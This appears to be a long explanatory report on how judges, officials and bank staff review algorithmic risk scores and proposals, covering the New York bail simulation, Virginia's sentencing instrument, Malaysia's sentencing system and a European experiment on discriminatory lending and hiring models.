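Weak review may still be better than none. A reviewer who catches only six of 100 wrongful fines, and cancels no correct ones, spares six drivers. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County that found staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But the benefit depends on whether reviewers correct more errors than they add, and many do not if Green is right that people usually make decisions worse when they depart from an algorithm.

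The value of human review also depends on what the authority would have done otherwise. Suppose a council's staff would make 80 mistakes in 1,000 cases without any tool, while a new tool would make 100 alone and 90 with human review. Review prevents ten of the tool's mistakes, but the council would have made ten fewer still without the tool, and it might not have bought the tool without promising the public a human check. If an authority would use the tool even without review, though, adding review is an improvement because it reduces the mistakes from 100 to 90.

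Approval before use also has a weakness, because nobody can foresee every case. Elish makes this point about autopilots. Engineers cannot program for every combination of events, and most accidents involve one that nobody anticipated. A credit tool could pass every test with excellent average accuracy and still refuse the applicant with the namesake's debt. He needs someone who can look at his file, and a council's vote three years earlier does not help him. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, similarly complains that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system and pays less attention to whether the person judged can question the decision.

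Green could answer that his scheme allows review of individual cases wherever an authority shows that such review works. The remaining disagreement is about what to do without that evidence. Green would keep the tool out of use, but many tools are already in use, and an applicant who has just been refused may reasonably prefer an untested reviewer to none. Majority approval is also a doubtful safeguard for defendants, because they are seldom popular with voters.

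### Clinical and statistical prediction

The opposite objection starts from a long line of psychological research that Paul Meehl began with a 1954 book. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish two ways of combining information about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert considers the information, sometimes with colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the mechanical or statistical method, an equation or other fixed procedure produces the prediction. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies comparing the two methods on a wide range of outcomes and found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate.

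Grove, Zald and colleagues combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Mechanical predictions, made by formula, were on average about 10% more accurate than clinical predictions, made by experts. Depending on the analysis, mechanical predictions were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinical predictions in only 6% to 16%. In many studies the two were about equally accurate. The advantage of mechanical prediction held across different tasks, kinds of expert and levels of experience.

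*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covers 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners. It reports a more modest result, that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall.

In their 2000 analysis, Grove and colleagues found that clinical predictions did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. This is a problem for anyone who values human review because the reviewer can meet the person. Interviews could still provide useful information, and Grove and Meehl count an interviewer's ratings among the data that a formula can use. For example, a probation officer could rate a defendant's remorse on a scale, and the formula could weight that rating based on past cases. Someone persuaded by this research might therefore want people to collect information but not to overrule the formula.

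However, most of this evidence compares experts with formulas, whereas a reviewer has both her own judgment and the formula's answer. She could accept the formula's answer in ordinary cases and depart from it only when she knew something decisive, such as that the defendant had already bought a plane ticket out of the country. In principle, she could then predict better than either the formula or an unaided expert. The research counts against overrides only if people who predict worse than a formula also choose badly when to depart from it, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

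### Treating like cases alike

Even if departures from the formula did not reduce accuracy, they might be unfair. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and both score 55. One file goes to a generous employee and the other to a strict one, and only the first applicant gets the loan, though she has done nothing to deserve better treatment. The formula would have given both the same answer, and if that answer was unjust, the lender could correct the formula for everyone at once.

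Green, drawing on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, writes that front-line officials constantly face a conflict between applying the same rules to everybody and responding to each person's circumstances, and that no balance between the two is objectively correct. People who favour human judgement give more weight to circumstances than people who object to overrides do.

But two defendants with the same score may differ in ways that no form records, so a judge who releases one and detains the other is not necessarily being inconsistent. A pattern of judges treating one racial group more harshly at the same score across many cases is more worrying, because unrecorded facts could explain the gap only if they differed by race. Replacing the judge with a formula would not necessarily help that group, though, because a formula can be consistently unfair. Green notes that many government algorithms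 are biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes.

### A simulation of New York bail decisions

The best-known estimate of how much worse human judgement does than an algorithm comes from bail decisions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared New York City judges with an algorithm they trained on cases from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It used only information that the judges had at the bail hearing. The main outcome was failure to appear in court, which is the risk New York judges assess when deciding on release.

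It is difficult to compare the judge's decisions with the algorithm's because nobody knows whether a defendant the judge jailed would have returned to court if released.

The researchers partly solved this problem by using differences between judges. Cases are assigned to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers have the algorithm pick the ten with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90, as if jailing them. The lenient judge actually released the remaining 80, so the researchers know which of them missed court. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose the extra ten to jail better than the strict judge did.

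The headline figures come from a broader simulation that ranks all defendants by predicted risk, so the researchers had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If the algorithm released as many people as the judges did, missed appearances would fall by up to 24.7%. If missed appearances stayed at the same level, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people. The researchers found that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

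These are large effects, and most of the people affected would be defendants who sat in jail unnecessarily. Some gap is not surprising, since Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, point out that people generally handle probabilities badly and consider this kind of prediction hard even for experienced judges. But the New York judges had not seen the algorithm's predictions, so they were not overriding them. The simulation estimates what would happen if a court always followed the algorithm, so it cannot show what judges would do after seeing the algorithm's proposals.

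### What the simulation leaves out

The simulation scores judges mainly on one goal, but judges may lawfully pursue several. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of missing court, and one is the only carer of a small child. A judge who releases the carer and jails the other has a reason, but the choice looks arbitrary if defendants are ranked only by risk. If the carer's risk were 35% instead, the same decision would count as a mistake under that ranking.

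To address this problem, Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes, including violent crime, and their algorithm did better on those too. They could not check for considerations that no data set recorded, such as who would look after the child. This matters less for bail in New York, where the law bases the decision on the risk of missing court, than it would for sentencing, where judges also weigh what the defendant deserves.

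But different goals probably do not explain everything. In later research on the New York judges, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This figure is a minimum, so some of the other 80% may also predict poorly.

A tool with a single goal may also change how judges weigh other goals. Green cites experiments in which a risk assessment led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight in simulated decisions. If that happens in real courts, closer agreement with the tool could mean that judges are predicting better, or that they are neglecting other factors the law allows them to consider.

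### The facts in dispute

Supporters of human review, critics like Green and advocates of the formula disagree partly about values, such as how much a hearing matters if it doesn't change the decision. But each position also relies on claims that evidence could test.

Anyone relying on human review needs to know how often reviewers defer. If bank employees or officials accept nearly every proposal, overrides can do little damage, and the main danger is that the public trusts a safeguard that does not exist. If judges depart from a third of proposals, how they choose those cases matters far more.

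The remedy for deference depends on why reviewers defer. Training or a different screen might help someone who follows a score out of misplaced faith in computers, but neither would help much if she is afraid of being blamed. Albright (2024) found that recommending leniency to bail judges increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, and suggests that the recommendation protected the judges' reputations if a released defendant later committed a violent crime.

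The most important question is whether reviewers' departures from the algorithm correct more errors than they introduce. The argument for review requires that they do, at least in the kinds of case its supporters want people to handle. Green and the advocates of the formula both expect that they generally do not, but draw opposite conclusions about who should have less power.

Finally, human review might work better if it were designed differently. Green treats this as an open question and mentions some promising results from asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. He doubts that design could fix everything, and he would still reject a tool he considers unjust even if review were perfect. But if an authority could show that its reviewers caught wrong proposals and left right ones alone, it would meet his demand for evidence and also answer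 much of the case against overrides.

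## What judges do with risk scores and proposed sentences

A "high risk" label does not specify a sentence, so it is usually hard to tell whether a judge followed it. Virginia made this easier by attaching a recommended outcome to low scores, and researchers have studied in detail how its judges responded. Malaysia's system proposes the sentence itself.

### Virginia's recommendation for low-risk offenders

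In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Stevenson and Doleac examined how the state's courts responded. A journal later published a revised version (2024), with further tests in an *Online Appendix* (2023).

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, required offenders to serve at least 85% of their sentences, and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, legislators also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. The state's sentencing commission built a risk assessment instrument to help choose which offenders to divert, piloted it in six judicial circuits, and introduced a revised version statewide on 1 July 2002.

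The commission designed the score to predict new convictions for felonies (serious crimes) within three years of a person's return to the community. It developed the score from a random sample of 1,500 nonviolent offenders. The form gave points for sex, age, employment, marital status, type of offence and criminal record. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more previous adult incarcerations.

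The instrument covered drug, larceny and fraud offenders with no violent convictions. It applied only if the sentencing guidelines already suggested jail (up to 12 months) or prison (longer). A probation officer or prosecutor filled in the worksheets after conviction. The cover sheet showed the judge the guideline range and, beneath it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A tick meant the offender had scored below a cut-off, which the commission had set to identify the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk.

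If the guidelines suggested jail, diversion meant probation or another sentence outside jail. Diversion could also mean a shorter stay in jail if the guidelines suggested prison. Judges could find the exact score further back in the worksheets, but it only ranked defendants against each other and did not give a probability of reoffending.

Virginia judges who went outside the sentencing guidelines had to explain why in writing. When the guidelines recommended diversion for a low-risk defendant, both diversion and the usual jail term complied, so the judge could impose either without giving a reason. This makes Virginia a useful test of how much a proposal influences people who can easily ignore it.

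### Comparing defendants on either side of the cut-off

Defendants with low scores would probably have received lighter sentences without any tick, because many of them had short criminal records. To isolate the effect of the tick, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. Two such defendants might differ by a point or two and be alike in nearly every other way, but only one would have a ticked box. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In simplified form, the equation is

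Y = α + β₁ × score + β₂ × above + β₃ × (score × above) + controls.

Y is the outcome, such as the length of the sentence, and "above" equals 1 for defendants over the cut-off and 0 for the rest. The terms with β₁ and β₃ let the outcome rise gradually with the score, at different rates on each side of the cut-off. β₂ is the jump at the cut-off, which the researchers attribute to the missing tick.

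The comparison would fail if prosecutors or probation officers had adjusted the points to get the result they wanted. Stevenson and Doleac found no obvious pile-up of scores on either side of the cut-off, but a small one would have been hard to see because the form gave points in whole numbers, often multiples of three, so scores clustered at certain values anyway. It is more reassuring that defendants' age, race, sex, recent convictions and guideline sentences did not change abruptly at the cut-off.

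In the 2019 version, defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac report almost the same estimate for sentence length in the appendix to the published version, where it equals a difference of 1.75 months when the average sentence was 10.7 months. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about five days to a little over three months.

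The tick recommending diversion clearly influenced sentences, but judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one, according to the 2019 version of the study. *Risk assessment as policy*, an article on immigration detention, cites similar figures from the study: judges overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it.

Neither the 44% nor the 57% shows how much the recommendation changed judges' decisions. Suppose judges would divert 38 of 100 borderline defendants from jail without a recommendation to do so, and 44 of the same 100 with one. The override rate would be 56%, which would make the recommendation look weak. The 44 cases in which judges followed it would make it look stronger than it is, because 38 of those defendants would have avoided jail anyway and the recommendation changed only six decisions.

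Some judges may have refused diversion for reasons unrelated to the score. Stevenson and Doleac cite research by Brandon Garrett and colleagues suggesting that judges were more likely to divert low-risk defendants in counties that offered an alternative, such as mental health treatment. Other judges may not have known what the tick meant. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes a survey of Virginia judges in which only 29% were "very familiar" with the instrument and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

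Judges often shared the decision with prosecutors and defence lawyers. About 12% of felony convictions came from trials and the rest from guilty pleas. In many of the plea cases, the prosecution and defence had already agreed on a sentence, which the judge could approve or reject. The worksheets were available during these negotiations, so when the study counts a judge as following or overriding the recommendation, a prosecutor may have made much of the decision.

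### Why incarceration did not fall

The comparison at the cut-off covers only borderline defendants. To estimate the instrument's effect on everyone eligible for it, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in two groups:

effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before).

Subtracting the change among ineligible defendants removes anything that affected all Virginia courts alike, such as a general move towards harsher sentences. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

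In their appendix, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the effect on incarceration was an increase of 1 percentage point, from a starting level of about 79%, which is too small to distinguish from no change.

The explanation seems to be that judges also treated a blank box as a warning. A tick meant that diversion was recommended, but a blank was not supposed to mean that jail was. After courts began using the instrument, sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest, according to the 2019 version. Legislators had wanted to jail fewer nonviolent offenders, but the courts jailed about as many as before and chose them somewhat differently.

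The commission designed Virginia's separate instrument for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences. Scores above three successive cut-offs raised the top of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Defendants just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it. But for people convicted of rape, the overall incarceration rate fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter, apparently because judges became more lenient towards defendants with low scores. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them a second opinion to cite if someone they had treated leniently committed another crime.

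Stevenson and Doleac found no reduction in crime from the nonviolent risk instrument. Crime should have fallen, even with the same number of people in jail, if the instrument had led judges to jail the most dangerous defendants and keep the safest out. In the 2019 version of the paper, the share of defendants with a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing rose by about 1 percentage point. The appendix gives the rise as 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

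One reason may be that the score was not very informative. Its area under the curve was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 that random guessing would give. Stevenson and Doleac built another instrument with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and gave it much more information, including race, but it reached only 0.591. The official instrument was therefore about as good as the data allowed, yet judges who always followed it would still have jailed many people who posed little danger.

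Judges also appeared to use the scores less as time passed. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that they did not find them useful.

### Leniency towards young defendants

Judges departed from the recommendations most clearly for defendants under 23. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young people tend to have high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because immature and impulsive people seem less to blame for what they do. A 20-year-old thief can be more likely to reoffend than a 40-year-old but less deserving of punishment.

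Older defendants were 15 percentage points more likely to count as low risk than young defendants with the same guideline sentence. In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that the instrument raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants and lengthened their sentences by about 12%. They estimated that the increases would have been 15 points and 53% if judges had followed every recommendation, so judges prevented most of the harm that strict compliance would have done to young defendants.

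Many of these overrides look like mistakes in prediction, but the sentences may have been right. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier research, including the New York bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, may have overestimated how badly judges predict, because some of the apparent errors could be deliberate leniency towards young people. New York's bail law leaves less room for such leniency, but Stevenson and Doleac expect judges to be reluctant to jail teenagers in bail cases too.

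Judges' discretion did not benefit everyone, though. The appendix compares defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence who appeared before the same judge, and controls for a second risk score that takes race into account. By my conversion of its logarithmic estimates, defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones, women about 12% shorter than men, and Black defendants about 12% longer than others.

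An override rate does not distinguish leniency towards a 19-year-old from harshness towards a Black defendant. Across the state, the instrument had no detectable effect on racial disparities, but they widened in the courts where it influenced judges most. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges in those courts were harsher on them than on other defendants with the same score.

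The estimates for full compliance depend on what counts as compliance, because "alternative punishment" does not name a sentence. The Stevenson and Doleac appendix tries four rules:

| Rule applied to every eligible defendant | Change in incarceration rate (percentage points) | Extra change for under-23s, relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No low-risk defendant is locked up | −19.3 | +12.1 |
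| Low-risk defendants get no time if the guidelines suggest jail, and 12 months in jail if they suggest prison | −7.3 | +7.6 |
| As in the row above, but everyone else gets the average sentence for their score and guidelines | +4.7 | +11.4 |
| No low-risk defendant is locked up, and everyone else gets that average sentence | −7.3 | +15.8 |

Young defendants fare worse relative to older ones under every rule, though this is partly because older defendants gain more from diversion. The effect on total incarceration is less certain. The increase in the third row is probably an artefact of how the simulation assigns sentences. If a judge jails nine similar defendants and releases the tenth, their average sentence is above zero, so the simulation assigns jail to all ten.

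The published version concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but increased sentences for young people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the simulation shows slightly more reoffending. This estimate is tentative because it assumes that the people judges jailed would have behaved like the people with the same scores whom judges released. If judges jailed people for reasons the form did not record, releasing them could have led to more crime than the simulation predicts.

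### Malaysia's proposed sentences

Malaysia's system proposes a sentence directly. The judiciary developed it with the company Sarawak Information Systems for the courts of Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026), a magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, first used it in February 2020, in cases under the Dangerous Drugs Act. In July 2021 the federal court registry announced a phased introduction in the lower courts of Peninsular Malaysia, where magistrates have also used it in an assault case.

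The judge or magistrate enters details such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs. The system then recommends a range based on past sentences in comparable cases in Sabah and Sarawak, even when the court is in Kuala Lumpur. The range reflects what other courts have done, whereas Virginia's score forecasts what the offender will do. Following the recommendation could make sentences more consistent, but it would also repeat any unfairness in the earlier ones.

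The institute describes three reported cases. In the first, from 2020, the system proposed 10 months in prison for a man who had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, and the magistrate imposed 12 to deter him and others. The High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. In a 2021 assault case in Kuala Lumpur, the system proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit, and the court imposed 1,800.

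The third case reached the High Court in Sandakan, Sabah, in 2025. The appellant had received the 10 months recommended by the system for possessing 0.07 grams of methamphetamine, and argued that this was excessive. The judge upheld the sentence because the magistrate had applied the right principles and considered everything relevant. The judge treated the sentence as the magistrate's own and did not address whether the recommendation was sound, although the system had also proposed 10 months in the 2020 case for a seventh of the quantity. Differences between the two offenders, such as their criminal records, might explain why the recommendations were the same.

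The three cases show that some Malaysian judges are willing to depart from the system's proposals. In both departures, the trial court imposed a harsher sentence than the system proposed. Three cases are too few to show how often judges follow the system, especially since a judge who accepts a proposal has less reason to discuss it in a judgment. As of July 2026, Malaysia had no specific rules on artificial intelligence in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for judges who use it. The government was consulting on a general bill on AI governance.

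### An ignored instrument and a review of 22 studies

In the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Pennsylvania's courts had to start consulting a new Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which is separate from the machine-learning system at the state's parole board. Dasha Pruss interviewed judges and other court officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the instrument, mainly for organisational reasons that had little to do with distrust of technology.

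A judge who never looks at the risk score has not reviewed it, so ignoring it is not algorithm aversion, and a better score would not change her decisions. Interviews cannot provide an override rate, but the rate would mean little here because judges who ignored the score would still have agreed with it in many cases by coincidence.

The broadest evidence is Jodi Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which points to somewhat larger effects. As summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it found that the use of risk assessment instruments was associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). If a court had been jailing 50 of every 100 defendants, an odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce that to about 39. If 30 of every 100 had been reoffending, an odds ratio of 0.85 would reduce that to about 27.

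Jailing 11 fewer people out of every 100 would be a considerable change, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Courts often adopt an instrument because they already want to jail fewer people, so incarceration might have fallen without it. Virginia had that aim, and the comparison with ineligible defendants showed no fall in incarceration.

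### Whether judges rely too much on proposals

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence from field studies does not suggest over-reliance or show judges using automated systems as mental shortcuts. They cite frequent overrides, small effects on outcomes, and the declining influence of the scores in Virginia. They think this should ease lawyers' fears about automation bias.

The evidence does count against the simplest version of that fear, in which judges approve whatever the computer suggests. But it says less about anchoring, because a judge can reject a proposal and still move towards it. Suppose a judge would have chosen a sentence s₀ without help, the proposal is a, and w measures its pull, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The final sentence is then

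s = (1 − w) × s₀ + w × a.

A judge who gives the proposed sentence a weight (w) below 1 will override it, unless the judge already agreed with it. In the Malaysian drug case, the system proposed 10 months and the magistrate gave 12, but the court record doesn't show what he would have given without the proposal. If he would have given 12 months anyway, w was 0 and the system had no influence. If he would have given 18, w was 0.75 and the system cut the sentence by six months.

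There are good reasons to expect risk scores and proposed sentences to have some influence on judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi themselves cite controlled experiments in which anchoring affected jurors and professional judges. One of these, *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (2006) by Birte Englich and colleagues, examined how irrelevant numbers influence legal experts' sentencing decisions. Judges have no good reason to let a dice roll influence a sentence, but a risk score contains at least a little information about the offender, so some influence is reasonable and over-reliance is harder to identify.

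Anchoring may occur in real courts too. Shawn Bushway and colleagues (2012) studied sentencing using mistakes in the calculation of guideline sentences, because the mistaken part of a recommendation reflects nothing about the defendant or the law. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list the study among those with evidence consistent with anchoring. In a 1975 study by Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges can evidently defer to a proposal, at least when it comes from a person they deal with regularly.

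Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. This measures influence more directly than an override rate does. However, the participants had already committed to an answer, so they may have been less likely to change their minds than a judge who sees the proposal first. They were also predicting whether someone would reoffend rather than choosing a sentence.

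The best evidence from real sentencing comes from Virginia, where judges rejected most recommendations for diversion but still gave noticeably different sentences to similar defendants on either side of the cut-off. The worksheets included the exact score, so a judge could have seen that a defendant had missed the cut-off by a point. The difference in sentences does not prove automation bias, because a ticked box recommending diversion was also official state policy, and a judge might have followed it out of respect for the legislature. It is harder to explain in this way why sentences rose for high-risk defendants, because their box was left blank and carried no recommendation.

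Risk scores and proposals can change individual decisions while having little effect on the average. Virginia's incarceration rate hardly moved because harsher treatment of some defendants offset leniency towards others. A randomised trial with bail judges in Wisconsin found no significant change in their error rates, but the proposals may still have changed some decisions.

A score can also change how a judge sees the defendant. According to the Prison Policy Initiative, Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin argue that a "high risk" label may make a defendant seem to have a bad character, even when the label is mainly due to his age. A judge who would normally be lenient towards a young man might then unknowingly punish him more severely for being young. Stevenson and Doleac cite an experiment in which practising judges read invented cases. Seeing a risk assessment increased the gap between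 the judges' sentences for richer and poorer defendants.

Finally, the conclusion may not apply to people with less independence than judges. The article on immigration detention found that officers at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement almost never overrode a recommendation to detain someone, and *risk assessment as policy* suggests that the officers may not have been free to decide. Studies of points-based scores also don't show how judges would respond to newer systems. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that large language models could in theory draw on documents such as clinical reports. A proposal that discussed the defendant's own history might persuade judges more than a ticked box, even if it was no more accurate.

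## What lenders' staff do with credit scores

Lenders' staff have less freedom than Virginia's judges, who could ignore a recommendation for diversion without giving a reason, because a lender decides how far its staff may depart from a credit score. Their decisions are also easier to prove wrong than a judge's sentence, at least when they approve a loan, because the lender later sees whether the borrower repays.

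### Cut-offs and overrides

A score becomes a proposal once the lender sets a cut-off, the lowest score at which it normally lends. Suppose the lender gains G when a borrower repays and loses L when a borrower defaults, and p is the probability of default. Lending is profitable on average if

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

If a lender gains €300 on a loan that is repaid and loses €2,700 on one that defaults (invented figures), it breaks even at a default probability of 10%, so it would set the cut-off at the score where about one borrower in ten defaults.

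Credit scoring appears to have raised profits at a large car-finance company by roughly $1,000 per loan, according to *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009). The company gained about as much from offering more generous loans to low-risk borrowers as from screening out high-risk ones.

An employee can override a score by approving someone below the cut-off or refusing someone above it. For example, an employee might approve an applicant whose score implies a 14% chance of default because she has just signed a permanent job contract that her credit record does not show, and the employee puts her risk at 8%. The employee might refuse another applicant, whose score implies a 6% chance, because his payslips look forged.

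The lender can learn whether an approval below the cut-off was a mistake, because it sees whether the borrower repays. It gets no such evidence from refusals, so it can tell much more easily when its staff are too generous than when they are too strict.

Bank supervisors have two reasons to want lenders to record and limit both kinds of override. One is credit losses. With the invented figures above, a borrower with a 20% chance of default costs the lender €300 on average, so 500 careless exceptions for such borrowers would cost €150,000. Staff whose pay depends on how many loans they make may not worry about these losses.

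The other reason is that staff may treat applicants with the same score unequally. Each exception could look reasonable on its own, and a pattern appears only if the lender records the score, the decision and the reason every time. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) raises this concern about American mortgage lenders, which do not always follow automated recommendations and could be departing from them in biased ways.

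A numerical limit is a crude safeguard, though, because it restricts good and bad overrides alike. If a branch may make 50 exceptions a year and has used them all by November, it has to refuse a December applicant who needs one, however strong her evidence is.

### Who gets a human decision

German banks often use a traffic-light system to determine which credit applications a person decides, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an article from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG). Green means approval and red means refusal. Yellow cases go to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances and makes the final decision but may never meet the customer. The front-desk staff who do meet the customer can see the score, but they cannot decide clear cases except under occasional special arrangements.

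Cost is one reason for this arrangement. In the invented example, an applicant with a 9% chance of default brings the lender an average profit of only €30, and a careful review could easily cost more than that. Review is also more likely to change the decision near the cut-off, where a little new information can matter. If the score implies a 30% chance of default, the employee would need very strong evidence to justify a loan.

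This reasoning works badly when the record is wrong. The applicant whose record wrongly includes a namesake's debt needs a reviewer more than most borderline applicants do, but the system treats his case as clear.

HIIG's interviews show that staff sometimes depart from the standard result and think they are right to do so. One business customer adviser said he would never have expected his bank to offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process the application manually. Other applicants may not have an adviser who asks a colleague, as this one did. HIIG concludes that human expertise is indispensable in lending, but the article gives no repayment figures, and the interviews do not show how often staff are right to make exceptions.

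Staff may also know little about the system they are supposed to correct. Some interviewees were unsure whether their bank used fixed rules or artificial intelligence. HIIG says most current systems use fixed if-then rules, and warns that staff without technical knowledge may accept recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

Some people drop out before there is an application to review. Bhutta and colleagues explain that in the United States, a loan officer or online tool first checks a prospective mortgage borrower's credit score and stated income. Someone with a low score may be discouraged from applying, and would then not appear in the lender's count of refusals or overrides.

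### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory proposals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played applicants. In the lending task, each received a loan of 100 units, which an imaginary project turned into 300. They could return any amount from 0 to 300 to the lender, and returned 108 on average. In the hiring task, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could.

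The researchers trained random forest models on the results to predict who would be in the top 30% at each task. A "fair" version used age, education, income and a score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence, which stood in for an interview. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans more weakly.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from the two countries, 705 of them in banking, each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the last group that the AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants also saw how the AI had graded each characteristic. The bankers' pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned.

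The professionals did not resist the discriminatory AI any more than the fair one, and they rated both as about equally fair, although the researchers had explained the difference. But they did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

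The full report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, gives separate results for the bankers. The table shows the average amount returned on a loan of 100 units:

| | Applicants the bankers chose | Applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Without AI, the bankers did no better than picking applicants at random, and seeing the AI's recommendations did not improve their choices. They would have earned more by following either version of the AI. The AI's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers trained the models on the same applicants the bankers later saw, with no separate test group.

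The professionals often rejected the AI's advice, but it still influenced them. Without AI, participants as a whole favoured women and Germans. The fair version removed the preference for women but did not stop German participants from favouring other Germans. The generic version turned the preference for women into a preference for men, most clearly among male participants, and made everyone less likely to choose Italians. Frequent overrides therefore did not protect applicants from the AI's bias or from the participants' own.

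These results combine bankers and recruiters. Without AI, the bankers did not discriminate by gender or nationality, so the findings about participants' own biases may apply more to hiring than to lending.

The experiment also gives only limited support to selective adherence, the tendency to follow a proposal more readily when it fits what one already believes. In their conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But their analysis shows that people's preferences affected their choices equally strongly with and without AI. Someone who prefers German applicants will often agree with an AI that favours them, but would have made many of the same choices without it.

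The bankers' discretion did not help the lender in this experiment, since they earned less than they would have by following the AI. It did not help applicants as a group either, because only one applicant in each pair could get the loan. However, the loans were part of a game and nobody had to repay them. The bankers also could not question applicants or check documents, so they had little chance to use the kind of knowledge that might justify overriding the AI in a real bank.

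### What the professionals said afterwards

The JRC then interviewed 13 of the participants, all volunteers. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the employer first. One asked whether he was supposed to take the candidate's perspective or the bank's. Gaudeul and colleagues quote him as saying, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." The interviewees saw themselves as representing the company and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

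In the experiment, the discriminatory AI chose borrowers who returned more money than those the fair AI chose. An employee who cares only about the bank's income would therefore have a reason to follow the discriminatory AI, even if she thought it unfair. If her employer wants her to reject discriminatory proposals, it will probably have to tell her so.

The participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also stresses this need. One participant said her workplace already had a rule that let staff depart from a suggested risk assessment if they had spoken to the customer and could justify a different view. The rule does not define what counts as a justification, and it cannot help applicants who never speak to staff.

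They also wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well. A lender could tell them which borrowers had repaid, but that might take years.

The AI models could take combinations of an applicant's characteristics into account, but many participants thought that the AI considered each characteristic separately, while they themselves could judge how the characteristics fitted together. Gaudeul and colleagues think the explanations encouraged this mistake by giving each characteristic its own grade. An easy-to-read explanation can therefore give a reviewer a bad reason to override the AI.

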